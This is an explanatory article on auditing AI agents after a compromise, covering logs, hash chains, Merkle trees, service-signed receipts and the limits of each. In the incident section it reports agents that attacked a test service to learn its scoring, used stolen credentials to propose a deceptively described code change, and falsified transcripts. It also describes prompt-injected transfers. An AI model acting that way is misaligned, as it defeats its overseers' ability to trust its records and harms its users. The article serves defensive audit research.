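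Hugging Face had inferred from the agents' actions that the attack was meant to steal the solutions to the test. The researchers, who could read the agents' reasoning in the transcripts, concluded that the agents mostly wanted to find out how the test was scored. A service's log can establish what an agent took, but it is much weaker evidence of why the agent took it.

The two companies' published accounts still didn't fully agree. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes or branches in its source code. OpenAI reports that agents modified a private repository and proposed a change to the code, although nobody accepted the change and its branch no longer exists. noze also mentions the proposal, so the difference is probably one of definition. A review of a repository's current contents can find nothing wrong even if an agent wrote to it earlier.

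The collection, decoding and matching would have worked the same way for hijacked agents, because none of them depended on why the agents acted. The case is less useful for separating legitimate actions from harmful ones. Hugging Face could treat activity from the outside sandbox as hostile, whereas the designer has to find eight harmful actions among 120 taken by the same software. The trail also didn't start with a poisoned invoice, because the agents had come up with the attack themselves.

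### Whether AI models can do the reconstruction

Investigators have little choice but to use AI to review 17,600 actions, and METR's researchers say they could not have done their own study in the time they had without it. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They report that it once overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, which they didn't notice for some time, and once invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under an innocent description, the model's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

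METR's examples don't give an error rate. Yun and colleagues measured one on a much narrower task, using saved runs from AgentDojo's simulated bank. The agents in these runs were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of 96 runs, half with a planted instruction and half without, 64 contained a suitable action. The researchers picked one value from each action, such as an account number, and had two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer three questions about it:

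1. Does the value appear in the user's own request?
2. Which earlier outside records contain it?
3. Which of those records did the agent cite as the basis for its action?

The last two questions have exact answers. For a value *s* and an action *a*:

H(s, a) = {outside records from before *a* that contain *s*}

J(s, a) = H(s, a) ∩ {records that the agent cited for *a*}

H shows where the value appeared, and J keeps only the records that the agent also cited. The agents cited their inputs by short labels such as "in-3", so working out J usually requires the table that links labels to records. In one case, a bill contained an account number, and the agent paid that account and cited "in-3". Sonnet correctly named the bill as the cited record both with and without the table, but its answer without the table was a guess.

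One experiment varied how much evidence the models received. These are the numbers of cases, out of 64, in which they found every earlier record that contained the value:

| Evidence supplied | Luna | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Tool log only | 60 | 64 |
| Tool log and the agent's own account | 55 | 63 |
| Tool log and the original inputs | 64 | 64 |
| All of these | 63 | 64 |

Finding the value was therefore fairly easy, and the agent's account of its own actions didn't help. The account also encouraged overconfident answers. In nine cases where Luna had the account but not the user's request, Luna's answer still specified, without evidence, whether the value was in the request. In the designer's case, such an answer would be a guess about who had asked for the $6,200 transfer.

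The other experiment tested what happened when the table of labels was missing. In 28 of the 64 cases, nobody could tell without the table which record the agent had cited, so the right response was to decline. Luna declined in seven of these cases and Sonnet in two. In the rest they named a source, and 12 of Luna's 21 unsupported answers and 22 of Sonnet's 26 matched the full record. A test that only checked answers against the truth would have counted these matches as successes, but an investigator with only the evidence supplied couldn't tell them from the wrong guesses.

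With the table, Luna gave a supported answer in 21 of the 28 cases and Sonnet in 24. But across all 64 cases, each model still got 15 wrong, sometimes by adding a record that didn't belong and sometimes by declining when the evidence was sufficient. A second opinion from another model is also a weak safeguard, because without the table Luna and Sonnet gave the same unsupported but correct answer in 11 cases. A simple program that matched text exactly and looked up the labels made no errors and declined whenever it should have.

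The study covers 13 banking tasks in one simulated bank, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have newer models than those tested. The program's score was perfect partly because the questions suited exact matching. Exact matching can establish that an account number appears in an invoice, but not whether "pay the usual suppliers" covers a particular transfer. It also can't prove that the invoice caused the transfer, because a cited source is only what the agent reported. It makes sense to have a model suggest which records to check and decode anything unusual, and to confirm each match with an ordinary text search. With 120 actions, the designer could do all the searching by hand.

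Judging whether an agent did something harmful is harder than finding an account number. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check every action in 149 recorded runs of office tasks. The model flagged 81.5 percent of the harmful runs and 11.8 percent of the safe ones. Having it check only the actions that a set of rules picked out cut the cost by 69 percent and halved the false alarms, but it then flagged only 72.8 percent of the harmful runs.

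These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues left out runs on which the test's two existing labels disagreed, and those are likely to be the difficult ones. Anthropic's safety systems also refused some requests, mostly about malicious runs, and the researchers counted each refusal as a flag. More than half of the runs they tested were harmful, whereas most runs in everyday use are not. If 10 runs in 1,000 were harmful, the same rates would produce about eight correct flags and 117 false ones. The method is therefore useful for deciding what a person should read first, but not for accusing anyone.

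### What agent logs leave out

Better analysis can't recover information that was never recorded. Kekatos and colleagues examined three public collections of agent runs and found explicit approvals in none of AgentDojo's 6,899 runs, six of the 483 in the second collection and two of the 571 in the third. All three collections recorded the order of events but not real timestamps. Without recorded approvals, an investigator can't tell whether the user confirmed an action or the agent took it alone. The missing timestamps make it difficult to match an entry to a bank's log or to tell whether it falls inside the compromise window.

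These are research collections, and the missing approvals partly reflect how the tests work. In AgentDojo the user gives only one instruction, at the start, and so has no chance to approve anything later. In another collection, where agents must ask customers before changing a booking or an order, 52.5 percent of 1,980 runs contained a clear approval before the change. Timestamps are also missing outside research collections. The OpenAI transcripts that METR's researchers received included approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. The researchers had to estimate those, and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

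Kekatos and colleagues propose recording 12 fields for every event, including the time, the tool, the action, the source of the information, the ID of any approval, and the state of the affected system before and after. Even a log with every field filled in may be too vague to use. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues studied, the log recorded a click in a web browser as the number of an element on the page, not the button's text. An investigator would know that the agent clicked on item 14, but not whether the button said "Cancel" or "Pay now".

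Other gaps arise inside the agent's software. When a conversation gets too long, the software replaces older parts with a summary, which may drop a limit the user had set. It may also save a claim to the agent's memory without noting that it came from a stranger's email. After a failed task, it may restore the files but not everything else the agent had been working with. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that a log of tool calls contains none of these events. If the designer's agent had stored the attacker's instruction on Monday and acted on it on Tuesday, the log would show Tuesday's transfer with no apparent cause.

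They built a recorder for these internal steps and tested it on 240 scripted runs, half of which contained a deliberate fault. Their method found the step that caused the fault in 16.7 percent of the faulty runs when it had only the tool calls, and in 98.3 percent when it had the full records. Removing the information on where each piece of text had come from lowered the second figure to 48.3 percent, the largest drop from any single omission they tried. They designed both the faults and the records meant to reveal them, so the method will probably do worse on real incidents.

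The extra records are small, averaging 524 bytes each, or about half a megabyte for a thousand steps, though the full text has to be stored separately. For agents that work by looking at a screen, Shah and Kathrotia estimate that screenshots of a thousand steps take up hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes. If the operator doesn't save the screenshots at the time, it can't recover them once the page has changed.

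## What a tamper-evident log proves and what it leaves out

Even a detailed log is weak evidence if someone could have edited it after the attack. Some operators therefore keep a tamper-evident log, which lets an outsider detect later changes to its entries. This protects integrity, meaning that the entries are still as the software first wrote them, but does not guarantee completeness, meaning that every relevant action has an entry. People easily confuse the two, and after a compromise a missing entry can do as much harm as an altered one.

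### Hashes and chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 32 bytes, usually written as 64 characters. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash, so anyone who kept a file's hash can check later whether the file has changed.

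Two hashes match only if the data is identical to the byte. Brömme (2026) points out in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that two systems may write the same event differently and so get different hashes, even if nobody has tampered with the record. A log therefore needs one fixed format, down to the order of the fields.

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking an agent's permissions on a separate machine, includes a typical version. The hash *h* of entry number *i*, with content *e*, is:

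h(i) = SHA-256(h(i − 1), i, e(i))

The first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous hash. Suppose the designer's operator kept a chain with only three entries (the four-character hashes are invented):

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 09:20, emailed the customer list | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Tuesday 11:31, requested a transfer of $6,200 | 7c1e | 3fa9 |
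| 3 | Tuesday 16:10, created an access key | 3fa9 | b052 |

Someone now changes $6,200 to $620. Anyone who recomputes the hash of entry 2 gets 91d4 instead of the stored 3fa9, which reveals the change. If the forger also replaces the stored hash with 91d4, entry 3 no longer matches, because it still lists 3fa9 as the previous hash. The forger can fix that by copying 91d4 into entry 3 and recomputing its hash, which becomes e6b7. The whole chain is now consistent, and only someone who had written down b052 could tell that it has changed.

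Deleting entry 2 would leave a gap in the numbering and a mismatch in entry 3. The checking program in *aiAuthZ* recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first break and its type. But deleting entry 3, the last entry, leaves a shorter chain with no break, so detecting the deletion again depends on somebody having kept the last hash.

When the retention period in *aiAuthZ* ends, the software erases the content of old entries but keeps their hashes, so the chain still verifies. An investigator could then prove that the agent made a request at 09:20 but could not read it. This is another reason for the designer to download the records early.

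### Signatures and checkpoints

A digital signature ties a log entry to the private key used to sign it, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the operator signs its log, people without the private key can't forge entries, but the operator or a thief who has copied the key can still rewrite the whole chain and sign it again.

Signatures also make an entry hard to disown. Security researchers call this non-repudiation, which Keita and Homan (2026) explain as a party being unable to deny later that it acted. Their paper, *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, concerns researchers who might misreport experiments. It proposes that an independent service hold the signing key, because a researcher who had it could sign anything. The same reasoning applies to an operator that signs its own log.

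*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists "action repudiation" among six main threats for agents, giving the example of an agent that denies having made a financial transfer. It proposes a hash-chained record of every action, signed with a key that a trusted part of the system protects. A signed entry for the $6,200 transfer would make it hard for the operator to deny that its software had sent the request. It wouldn't show that the designer wanted the transfer, because an agent uses the same key whether or not it has been hijacked. A signature also doesn't help with an action that has no entry in the log.

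Somebody else has to hold a checkpoint to stop the operator from rewriting the chain. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, defines a checkpoint as a description of the log's complete state at some time. For a simple chain, the latest hash is enough. If an outside party had received b052 on Tuesday evening, the forged chain ending in e6b7 would not match it. The outside party can be an auditor, a public log or a storage service that doesn't allow overwriting. Brömme, who uses a blockchain, says a match proves only that the record existed in this form by the time of the checkpoint, so the record could still be false.

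A checkpoint protects only the entries made before it. If the operator sends one every midnight, someone could rewrite Monday's 09:20 entry without leaving a trace at any time in the next 14 hours and 40 minutes. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, accept this limit. They aim to protect events recorded before the logger goes wrong, and they assume nobody knows when that will be. More frequent checkpoints shorten this window. Brömme suggests sending the hashes of high-impact actions, such as calls to outside tools, immediately and those of routine actions in batches.

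### Merkle trees

Checking a chain means recomputing every entry, and an operator may not want to hand over a log that also covers other customers. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. *Verifiable data structures*, from transparency.dev, illustrates this kind of tree with four records, here called A, B, C and D. The software hashes each record, combines the hashes of A and B into one hash and those of C and D into another, then combines these two into a hash called the root. A change to any record changes the root.

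To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The designer hashes C, combines the result with the hash of D, combines that with the hash for A and B, and compares the outcome with the root in a trusted checkpoint. This is an inclusion proof. It takes two hashes for four records, and doubling the size of the log adds only one more. In general, as Cox (2019), in *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*, explains, the length of the proof grows with the logarithm of the number of records. For a log of one million entries:

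log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.93, which rounds up to 20 hashes

20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

The documentation for the logging software Quipu-Log gives the same figures. A proof of that size would let the designer check the entry for the $6,200 transfer without seeing anyone else's entries.

A similar proof, called a consistency proof, shows that a newer checkpoint extends an older one without changing the earlier entries. Crosby and Wallach's method works only if auditors keep asking the logger for both kinds of proof. An operator could also show one version of the log to the designer and another to an auditor, who would discover this only by comparing their checkpoints. If the operator had signed both checkpoints, it could hardly deny having issued them.

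An inclusion proof can establish that the log contains a particular transfer, but not that it contains every transfer.

### Why a verified log can still be incomplete

It's tempting to argue that a log is signed and chained, so it shows everything the agent did. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. The signatures are valid, so the entries come from someone with the operator's key.
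2. The chain is unbroken and matches an outside checkpoint, so nobody has since changed, removed or reordered the entries that the checkpoint covers.
3. Each entry was true when the software wrote it.
4. Every action produced an entry.

Cryptography can show that a log's signatures and chain are valid. A conclusion about what the agent did also depends on whether the entries were true when written and whether every action was logged, which cryptography can't show.

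It isn't safe to assume that the records in a log are accurate or complete. METR found that agents in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident had falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. In 2025 Microsoft fixed a flaw that had caused audit logs to omit the names of some files opened by its assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025).

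A log can pass every check even if the software never recorded one of the agent's actions. Suppose the operator's software had failed to record the access key. The chain would have two entries on Tuesday afternoon, and the agent's next action, perhaps an ordinary email at 16:30, would become entry 3 with 3fa9 as its previous hash. The numbering would have no gap, because the software assigns a number only when it writes an entry. All the hashes would match and the signatures would be valid. An outside checkpoint would also match, because the operator computed it from the same incomplete log.

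A log can also be incomplete even when it works correctly. For example, the agent's log doesn't record what someone did directly with the new access key. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines hash chains, Merkle trees and a blockchain, lists completeness as "an explicit non-goal", because the recorder can protect only the events that reach it.

### A test with 28 false records

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain would catch false records written by an agent's own software. They added a chain to aider, a coding agent, and changed the software to falsify its record during the run. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the AI model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

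That result follows from how a hash chain works, because the software had computed each hash from the false text. A second log caught all 28. The researchers had placed a logger between the agent's software and the model, where it copied every message and the agent's software could not change the copies. They then compared the agent's record with this outside log, treating messages missing from the agent's record as omissions and messages found only there as inventions.

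In a harder test, all the rules for the comparison were fixed before 84 runs with GPT-5.5 were collected. The comparison found 64 of 66 planted changes, with no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. Careful reading was much less reliable. Given 115 altered records and their originals, one at a time, Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49 percent of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5 percent of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 85 percent but wrongly suspected 42 percent of the originals. Human readers, with three judging each record and the majority deciding, caught 37 percent and wrongly suspected 10 percent.

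The second log also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several together, SWE-agent refused them and recorded neither the calls nor the refusal. For this or a similar reason, 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with GPT-5.5 had incomplete records that looked orderly. The refused calls did no damage, but an investigator would want to know what the model had tried to do.

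Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that outsiders could check without trusting the agent's own software. Three kept a log designed so that entries could only be added, but the agent's own software wrote it. The other 13 kept no such log.

Their remedy also has limits. If the agent's software gives the model false information, the log of messages will contain it too. The researchers tried this by having the software report failed tests as passed. They caught it in all 11 relevant runs, but only because they had separately logged how each test program ended. An operator that controls the second log could rewrite it, though the model provider may have its own copies. In this study, the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs matched. The tasks were also short programming jobs in a closed test environment. For a bank transfer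 or an email, the second log would have to come from the bank or the mail server.

### Three verdicts on a claim

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, turn the difference between integrity and completeness into a procedure. They argue that nobody can check a statement such as "our agent is safe" until it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. All of this has to be settled before anyone looks at the records. A claim that every action in some group complied with a policy can then receive one of three verdicts:

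- Contradicted: the records establish that at least one of the actions broke the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for that period.
- Supported: there is evidence that the records captured every action in the group, and each one complied.
- Undecidable: anything else. The auditor then names the missing record.

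They work through an invented case. A firm states that "a person approves every external email" its document agent sends. To make this checkable, they narrow it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. The policy requires that a signed-in person approve a grant before each email goes out, and that the grant name the recipient and the hash of the attachment. The agent writes one log, the authorisation server writes a log of grants, and the mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass, writes a log of deliveries. The case has five states of evidence:

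| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step but allow email to any domain | Undecidable. Settings show what the agent could do, not what it did in March |
| B | All three logs agree on one email's recipient and attachment, and the approval came four seconds before delivery | This email complied. Supporting the claim about March means matching every other email too |
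| C | The gateway delivered another email. The agent's log has a confirmation from its chat window, but the complete log of grants has no grant for it | This email broke the policy, so the claim about March is contradicted |
| D | The agent's log names no grant for a third email, and the firm lost that hour of the grant log when it moved its storage | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The agent's log is signed, chained and valid, and contains three emails. The gateway's log has four from the same account | Undecidable for the fourth email |

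In state D, reporting a violation would be a mistake, because the lost record might have contained the grant, though no surviving record does. In state E, the agent may have sent the extra email by a route that it doesn't log, its software may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. A gateway that recorded which program sent each email could settle the question. The designer has the same difficulty with any entry in a service's log that has no match in the transcript.

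### A confirmation is not a grant

The verdict in state C depends on which system recorded the user's approval. A confirmation is a click or a typed "yes" in the agent's own interface, which the agent's software records. A grant comes from the authorisation server, which prompts the user to sign in and keeps its own log. A hijacked agent could record a confirmation that nobody gave, or show the user one recipient and send the email to another, but it doesn't control the server's log.

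Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) take the same view in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft standard that an IETF working group adopted and has since replaced with its own version. They write that confirmations during a task "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and that the agent must tie them to a grant from the authorisation server. The server might, for example, send a prompt to the user's phone and wait for the answer. They admit that the existing protocol for such prompts doesn't fit well when an agent needs approval mid-task.

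A genuine grant can be too broad to show whether anyone approved a particular action. The designer had given the agent standing permission to send transfers from the business account, which covered the attacker's $6,200 as well as every honest payment. The server's log would therefore contain a valid grant for a transfer the designer never approved. Zhao and colleagues want grants to include the details that determine what an action does, which for a transfer would be the amount and account number. They point out that the IETF draft's minimum list of fields for audit records omits these details. A log could meet that minimum but show only that the agent had permission to make some transfer.

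Neither kind of record shows what the user understood. Zhao and colleagues warn that requiring separate approval for every action may encourage people to trust the machine and approve without thinking. Their policy lets one grant cover several documents for the same recipient, and an auditor can still check that grant against the emails sent.

### Why support needs independent records

Zhao and colleagues prove that three conditions are necessary for a verdict of "supported". In their proofs, they assume that the agent and the team running it may leave actions out of their own log but never invent any. They also assume that independent writers, such as the mail gateway, accurately record everything that passes through them, and that the agent's team can't alter those records.

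All three proofs compare two possible histories, *w*₁ and *w*₂. The claim is true in *w*₁ and false in *w*₂, but both leave the same records *R*:

R(w₁) = R(w₂)

Anyone who judges by the records alone has to give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in *w*₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in *w*₁, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

The first condition is coverage, meaning evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation. Suppose every email the agent sent in March complied with the policy, and an auditor has only the agent's log to support that claim. If the agent had also sent an email that broke the policy and left it out of the log, the claim would be false but the log would be the same. The log alone could therefore never have supported the claim.

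Even if a person approved every email, the agent's own record of the approvals can't prove it, because the same record could exist if one of the emails had never been approved. An independent record that omits the recipient can't prove it either, because the person might have approved sending the email to someone else.

The last condition is that the auditor check completeness separately from integrity. If the log omits an email the agent sent, the signed entries and an outside checkpoint computed from them still verify, just as they would if the email had never been sent. Signing and chaining therefore cannot make up for missing coverage. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with the 28 false records.

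It is much easier to disprove than to prove that the agent had a grant for every email it sent. If the gateway shows that the agent sent an email, and the complete log of grants contains no grant for it, those records contradict the claim, no matter how many other emails are missing.

The assumption that an agent never invents an entry is doubtful after a compromise. It failed in half of the 28 false records, where the software added a sentence, and the falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face incident are another reason to doubt it. An attacker in control of an agent might invent evidence against its operator to mislead an investigation, though the operator is unlikely to do so. A violation that appears only in the agent's log is therefore weaker evidence than one that a bank or mail server also recorded. The three conditions are necessary but not sufficient. For instance, a gateway's log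 does not record email that the agent sends without going through the gateway. The researchers have not yet tested the method on real records.

### What each verdict lets the designer do

The designer can use the same procedure if the policy was already in force during the compromise. Suppose the designer had told the agent to pay only payees already saved at the bank. The designer would then test whether every transfer from the business account between Monday 09:00 and Thursday 10:00 went to a payee who was already saved. This test needs the list of transfers and the list of payees with the date each was added, both of which the bank writes.

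The $6,200 transfer contradicts the claim, and would even if half the transcript were missing. One authenticated violation can support a complaint to the operator or a dispute with the bank. The complaint also needs evidence that the agent sent the request, which the transcript's entry for Tuesday 11:31 provides. The contradiction doesn't establish why the agent made the transfer or who has to bear the loss. Zhao and colleagues state that their verdicts don't decide legal liability.

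Clearing the agent of everything else takes far more evidence, and the designer can only do it for one kind of action at a time. Transfers are the easiest, because money can't leave the account without the bank recording it. If all the other transfers went to saved payees, that supports a narrower claim that excludes the $6,200, and the designer can leave those payments alone unless an amount looks wrong. Email is harder, because the mail server's log covers only the messages that passed through it, and the agent could also have sent text to a stranger through a form on a website.

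The designer can't establish whether the holder of the access key copied files from the shared drive, because the service doesn't log downloads. Studying the agent's log more carefully won't settle the question. The designer should take the same precautions as if the files had been copied, such as changing any passwords stored in them, but shouldn't tell clients that a theft definitely happened or that it didn't.

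An undecidable verdict still identifies the record to ask for. If the operator has lost that record, Zhao and colleagues would report the loss as a failure of record-keeping, separately from the verdict on the agent. They leave open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the needed information, and the answer may depend on whether the operator had a legal duty to keep it. To avoid the problem in future, they advise operators to send consequential actions through a component that the agent doesn't control and that keeps its own record. A receipt signed by the service that carried out the action can serve the same purpose.

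## Records signed by the services the agent used

When the designer's agent requested the $6,200 transfer, the bank could have signed a record of the request. Neither a hijacked agent nor its operator has the bank's signing key, so neither could forge or alter that record. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that every service an agent uses should issue such receipts. Figuera compares the idea to Apple's Find My network, in which passing iPhones report the position of a lost item that has no internet connection.

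Banks and mail providers already keep logs that the agent can't alter, but these may expire before the designer asks for them. A published signed receipt can still be checked even if the service later loses or edits its own log.

### How Sello works

Figuera's protocol, in a draft dated 30 May 2026, is called Sello, Spanish for "seal". It relies on pairs of keys. The user has a pair for encryption: anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. Each service has its own pair for signing. The protocol then runs as follows:

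1. The authorisation server puts the user's public encryption key into the agent's access token, along with a list of acceptable logs, and signs the token. An agent that swaps in a different key makes the token invalid.
2. The agent presents the token to a service, which checks the signature and then carries out or refuses the request.
3. The service writes a short description of what happened, encrypts it with the user's public key and signs the result.
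4. The service submits the signed receipt to a public log, which is a Merkle tree whose checkpoints independent witnesses also sign. The log returns an inclusion proof.
5. Later, the user computes the hash of the token and asks each log for the receipts filed under it.
6. For each receipt, the user verifies the inclusion proof, looks up the service's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the contents.

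The last two steps don't involve the agent, so they work even if the operator has deleted the transcript. They do require an exact copy of each token. If the designer's agent renewed its token every hour, it used more than 50 tokens during the compromise, each with a different hash. The designer would need copies of them from somewhere other than the compromised software.

Because the log is public, it matters which parts of a receipt outsiders can read:

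| Field | Who can read it | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing key's ID | Anyone | Which service signed | What the agent did there |
| Hash of the token | Anyone | Which receipts share a token | The token and the user's name |
| Log address, version, signature method | Anyone | Where and how to check the receipt | Everything about the action |
| Agent identifier | User | Which token the agent presented | Whether the agent or a thief presented it |
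| Type of action | User | For example, a call to a tool | The details of the call |
| Hashes of the input and output | User | Whether a copy the user already has is exact | The amount, recipient or text |
| Result | User | Success, error or refusal | Why |
| Time | User | The time on the service's clock | Whether that clock was right |
| Optional fields | User | Whatever the service adds | |

An outsider could therefore count how often one token was used at a particular bank, but not see any payments. Anyone who steals the token can look up the same list.

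The hashes would help with the designer's transfer, which timed out before the bank returned a reference. The transcript still contains the request, so the designer could match it to the bank's receipt by comparing hashes instead of times and amounts. If a thief had used a stolen token, there would be no transcript of the request. The designer would then know that a transfer had succeeded, but not the amount or recipient, unless the bank had used the optional fields.

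Receipts take little computing time to create and check. On an Apple laptop, Figuera measured a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 to check one. Each receipt is 467 bytes regardless of the size of the action, and checking 100,000 of them would take about 32 seconds. The tests used a simulated log on the same machine, so they leave out the time needed to reach a real one. A service can submit receipts in the background to avoid slowing the agent down, but the log will then show a time later than the action itself.

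### Backdated receipts

A thief who has copied a service's signing key can forge receipts and backdate them, as with a stolen certificate key. *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), a draft format for recording decisions made by language models, states that the format alone can't distinguish these forgeries from genuine earlier receipts.

Sello goes by the time at which the log added the receipt, because the thief doesn't control it. Once a service has revoked its key, users reject every receipt that the log added at or after the revocation time and keep the earlier ones. Suppose a thief forges a receipt from a shop for an order that the designer's agent never placed:

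| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 15:00 | The time the thief writes in the false receipt |
| Tuesday 10:00 | The thief copies the shop's key |
| Wednesday 12:00 | The shop's revocation takes effect |
| Wednesday 18:00 | The log adds the false receipt |

The designer rejects the receipt because, by the log's time, it arrived six hours after the revocation. The time written in the receipt is before the theft, which would make it look genuine if judged by that time alone.

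If the thief had been quicker and the log had added the receipt on Tuesday at 18:00, users following the rule would accept it. Figuera acknowledges this gap between theft and revocation, and says that the only way to do better is to change keys for every request, which has its own drawbacks. If the shop can establish when the theft happened, it could set the revocation time back to Tuesday 10:00, much like the invalidity date of a certificate. But users would then also reject 26 hours of genuine receipts, which the shop would have to reissue under a new key.

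The rule also depends on the log's clock. Sello's reference log is Rekor, run by Sigstore, a project for signing software. According to Sigstore's *Timestamps*, the time in Rekor's first version comes from the log's internal clock and isn't part of the Merkle tree, so someone could change it without detection. The witnesses' signatures on the tree therefore don't protect the time.

Rekor's second version fixes this by having users get a signed time from a separate timestamp authority. But Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* says this version also drops the search index and the entry type for Sello's receipt format, so Sello would need adapting. Sigstore has since decided to keep the first version as the default on its public log. The checking software can also fail. Some releases of Sigstore's Python library accepted a log time that nobody had signed, according to OSV's *sigstore has insufficient validation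 of integration timestamp during verification*.

### Three places to sign

Most other designs keep the signing key closer to the agent. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the model signs a receipt for each tool call. If the model reports five search results but the receipt lists three, a checking program finds the mismatch. The check should also work under prompt injection, where the attacker influences the model's output but not the software that signs. It fails if a tampered plug-in runs inside that software. In *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, Sahu (2026) uses a separate component beside the agent to sign receipts, and warns that anyone who controls the signer can invent events, leave them out or re-sign an edited history.

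In other designs, a gateway signs the records. *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026) describes a gateway that signs each decision to allow or refuse a tool call, without recording the content of the request. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes one that also holds the agent's credentials. This authenticator is a separate program that uses a different key for each service and keeps the keys in the computer's security chip, so that neither the agent nor malicious code can copy them. The user signs a list of permitted services and actions with a passkey, the kind of login key that phones and computers already store. For each risky action, the authenticator sends a summary to the user's phone, and the user's approval covers only that action.

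The authenticator signs a record of every request it approves or refuses and chains the records together. It also sends the latest hash to the service with each request, so every service has a checkpoint. If the designer had marked transfers as risky, the $6,200 transfer would have needed approval on the phone, though the designer might have approved it without reading the prompt.

These records show that the authenticator signed a request, but not whether the bank carried it out. File edits that need no credential never reach the authenticator, so it has only the agent software's report of them. An administrator on the computer can also stop the authenticator, though this leaves a detectable gap.

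The three arrangements compare as follows:

| Who signs | What a compromised agent could forge | What it could suppress | Use of a stolen token elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's software | Any record, if the attacker's code runs inside the software | Any record, under the same condition | Leaves no record |
| A gateway or authenticator | Nothing without control of the signer, but it could misreport local actions | Actions that don't pass through it, such as those in a logged-in browser | The authenticator ties tokens to its hardware key, so a copied token doesn't work. An ordinary gateway has no record |
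| The receiving service | Nothing without the service's key | Actions at services that issue no receipts | Leaves a receipt |

A receipt from the service would also narrow down cases like the one Zhao and colleagues leave undecided, where a mail gateway shows an extra email from an account the agent shares with people. The receipt would identify the token used, but not who used it.

A genuine receipt, like any signed entry, doesn't prove that the user wanted the action. Toraman (2026) states in *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* that such a receipt is not a claim that a named person approved the action beforehand or that any physical effect occurred.

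Records from both sides can be combined. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) defines a format that separates actions the agent "dispatched" from those it "confirmed", and "confirmed" requires a hash of the actual response. The designer's timed-out transfer would count only as dispatched. The format also grades the other party's contribution as no usable evidence, a signed acknowledgement, or a signed result. The basic check tests only whether references to this evidence are present and well formed, so someone still has to verify the bank's signature.

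### Limits of service receipts

An empty log could mean that the agent did nothing or that it used only services that don't issue receipts. Figuera suggests having a few chosen services send regular "heartbeat" receipts, so that a missing one would point to interference. The operator could block these too, and sending them directly to the user would only partly fix this. Even if every heartbeat from the designer's bank arrived, that would show only that the bank's receipts were getting through, not whether the agent had used other banks.

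A log that holds twenty receipts can also return only ten, and all ten will pass every check. Figuera gives three remedies: the log can sign a statement that its answer is complete, the user can download the whole log and search it, or services can submit each receipt to several independent logs. Sello's current version guarantees none of these.

A service that colludes with the operator can sign a false receipt. Figuera argues that a real action often involves several services, so a receipt that no other service supports is suspicious. This check is useful but not conclusive, and it doesn't help when an action involves only one service. A dishonest service could also sign the same event twice. To catch this, the user counts receipts as one if they match in service, token, action, input, output and time to the second.

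If the user loses the private encryption key, all past receipts become unreadable. Sello has no means of recovery, and Figuera leaves the problem for later. Backups help, but if a copy of the key is kept on the computer where the agent runs, a malicious package could use it to read the user's whole history.

Some actions never reach an outside service. If an agent deletes a file on the user's own computer, only that computer can record it. Figuera mentions a separate design, *Right to History*, that records actions in the core of the operating system, but it requires the user to control the machine, so it wouldn't work for an agent that runs on its operator's servers.

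### Why services might not issue receipts

Figuera says that services "wouldn't" issue Sello receipts in 2026, and puts current adoption at zero. That might change if a regulator required receipts, if payment systems settled only transactions that have them, or if customers paid more to deal with services that issue them.

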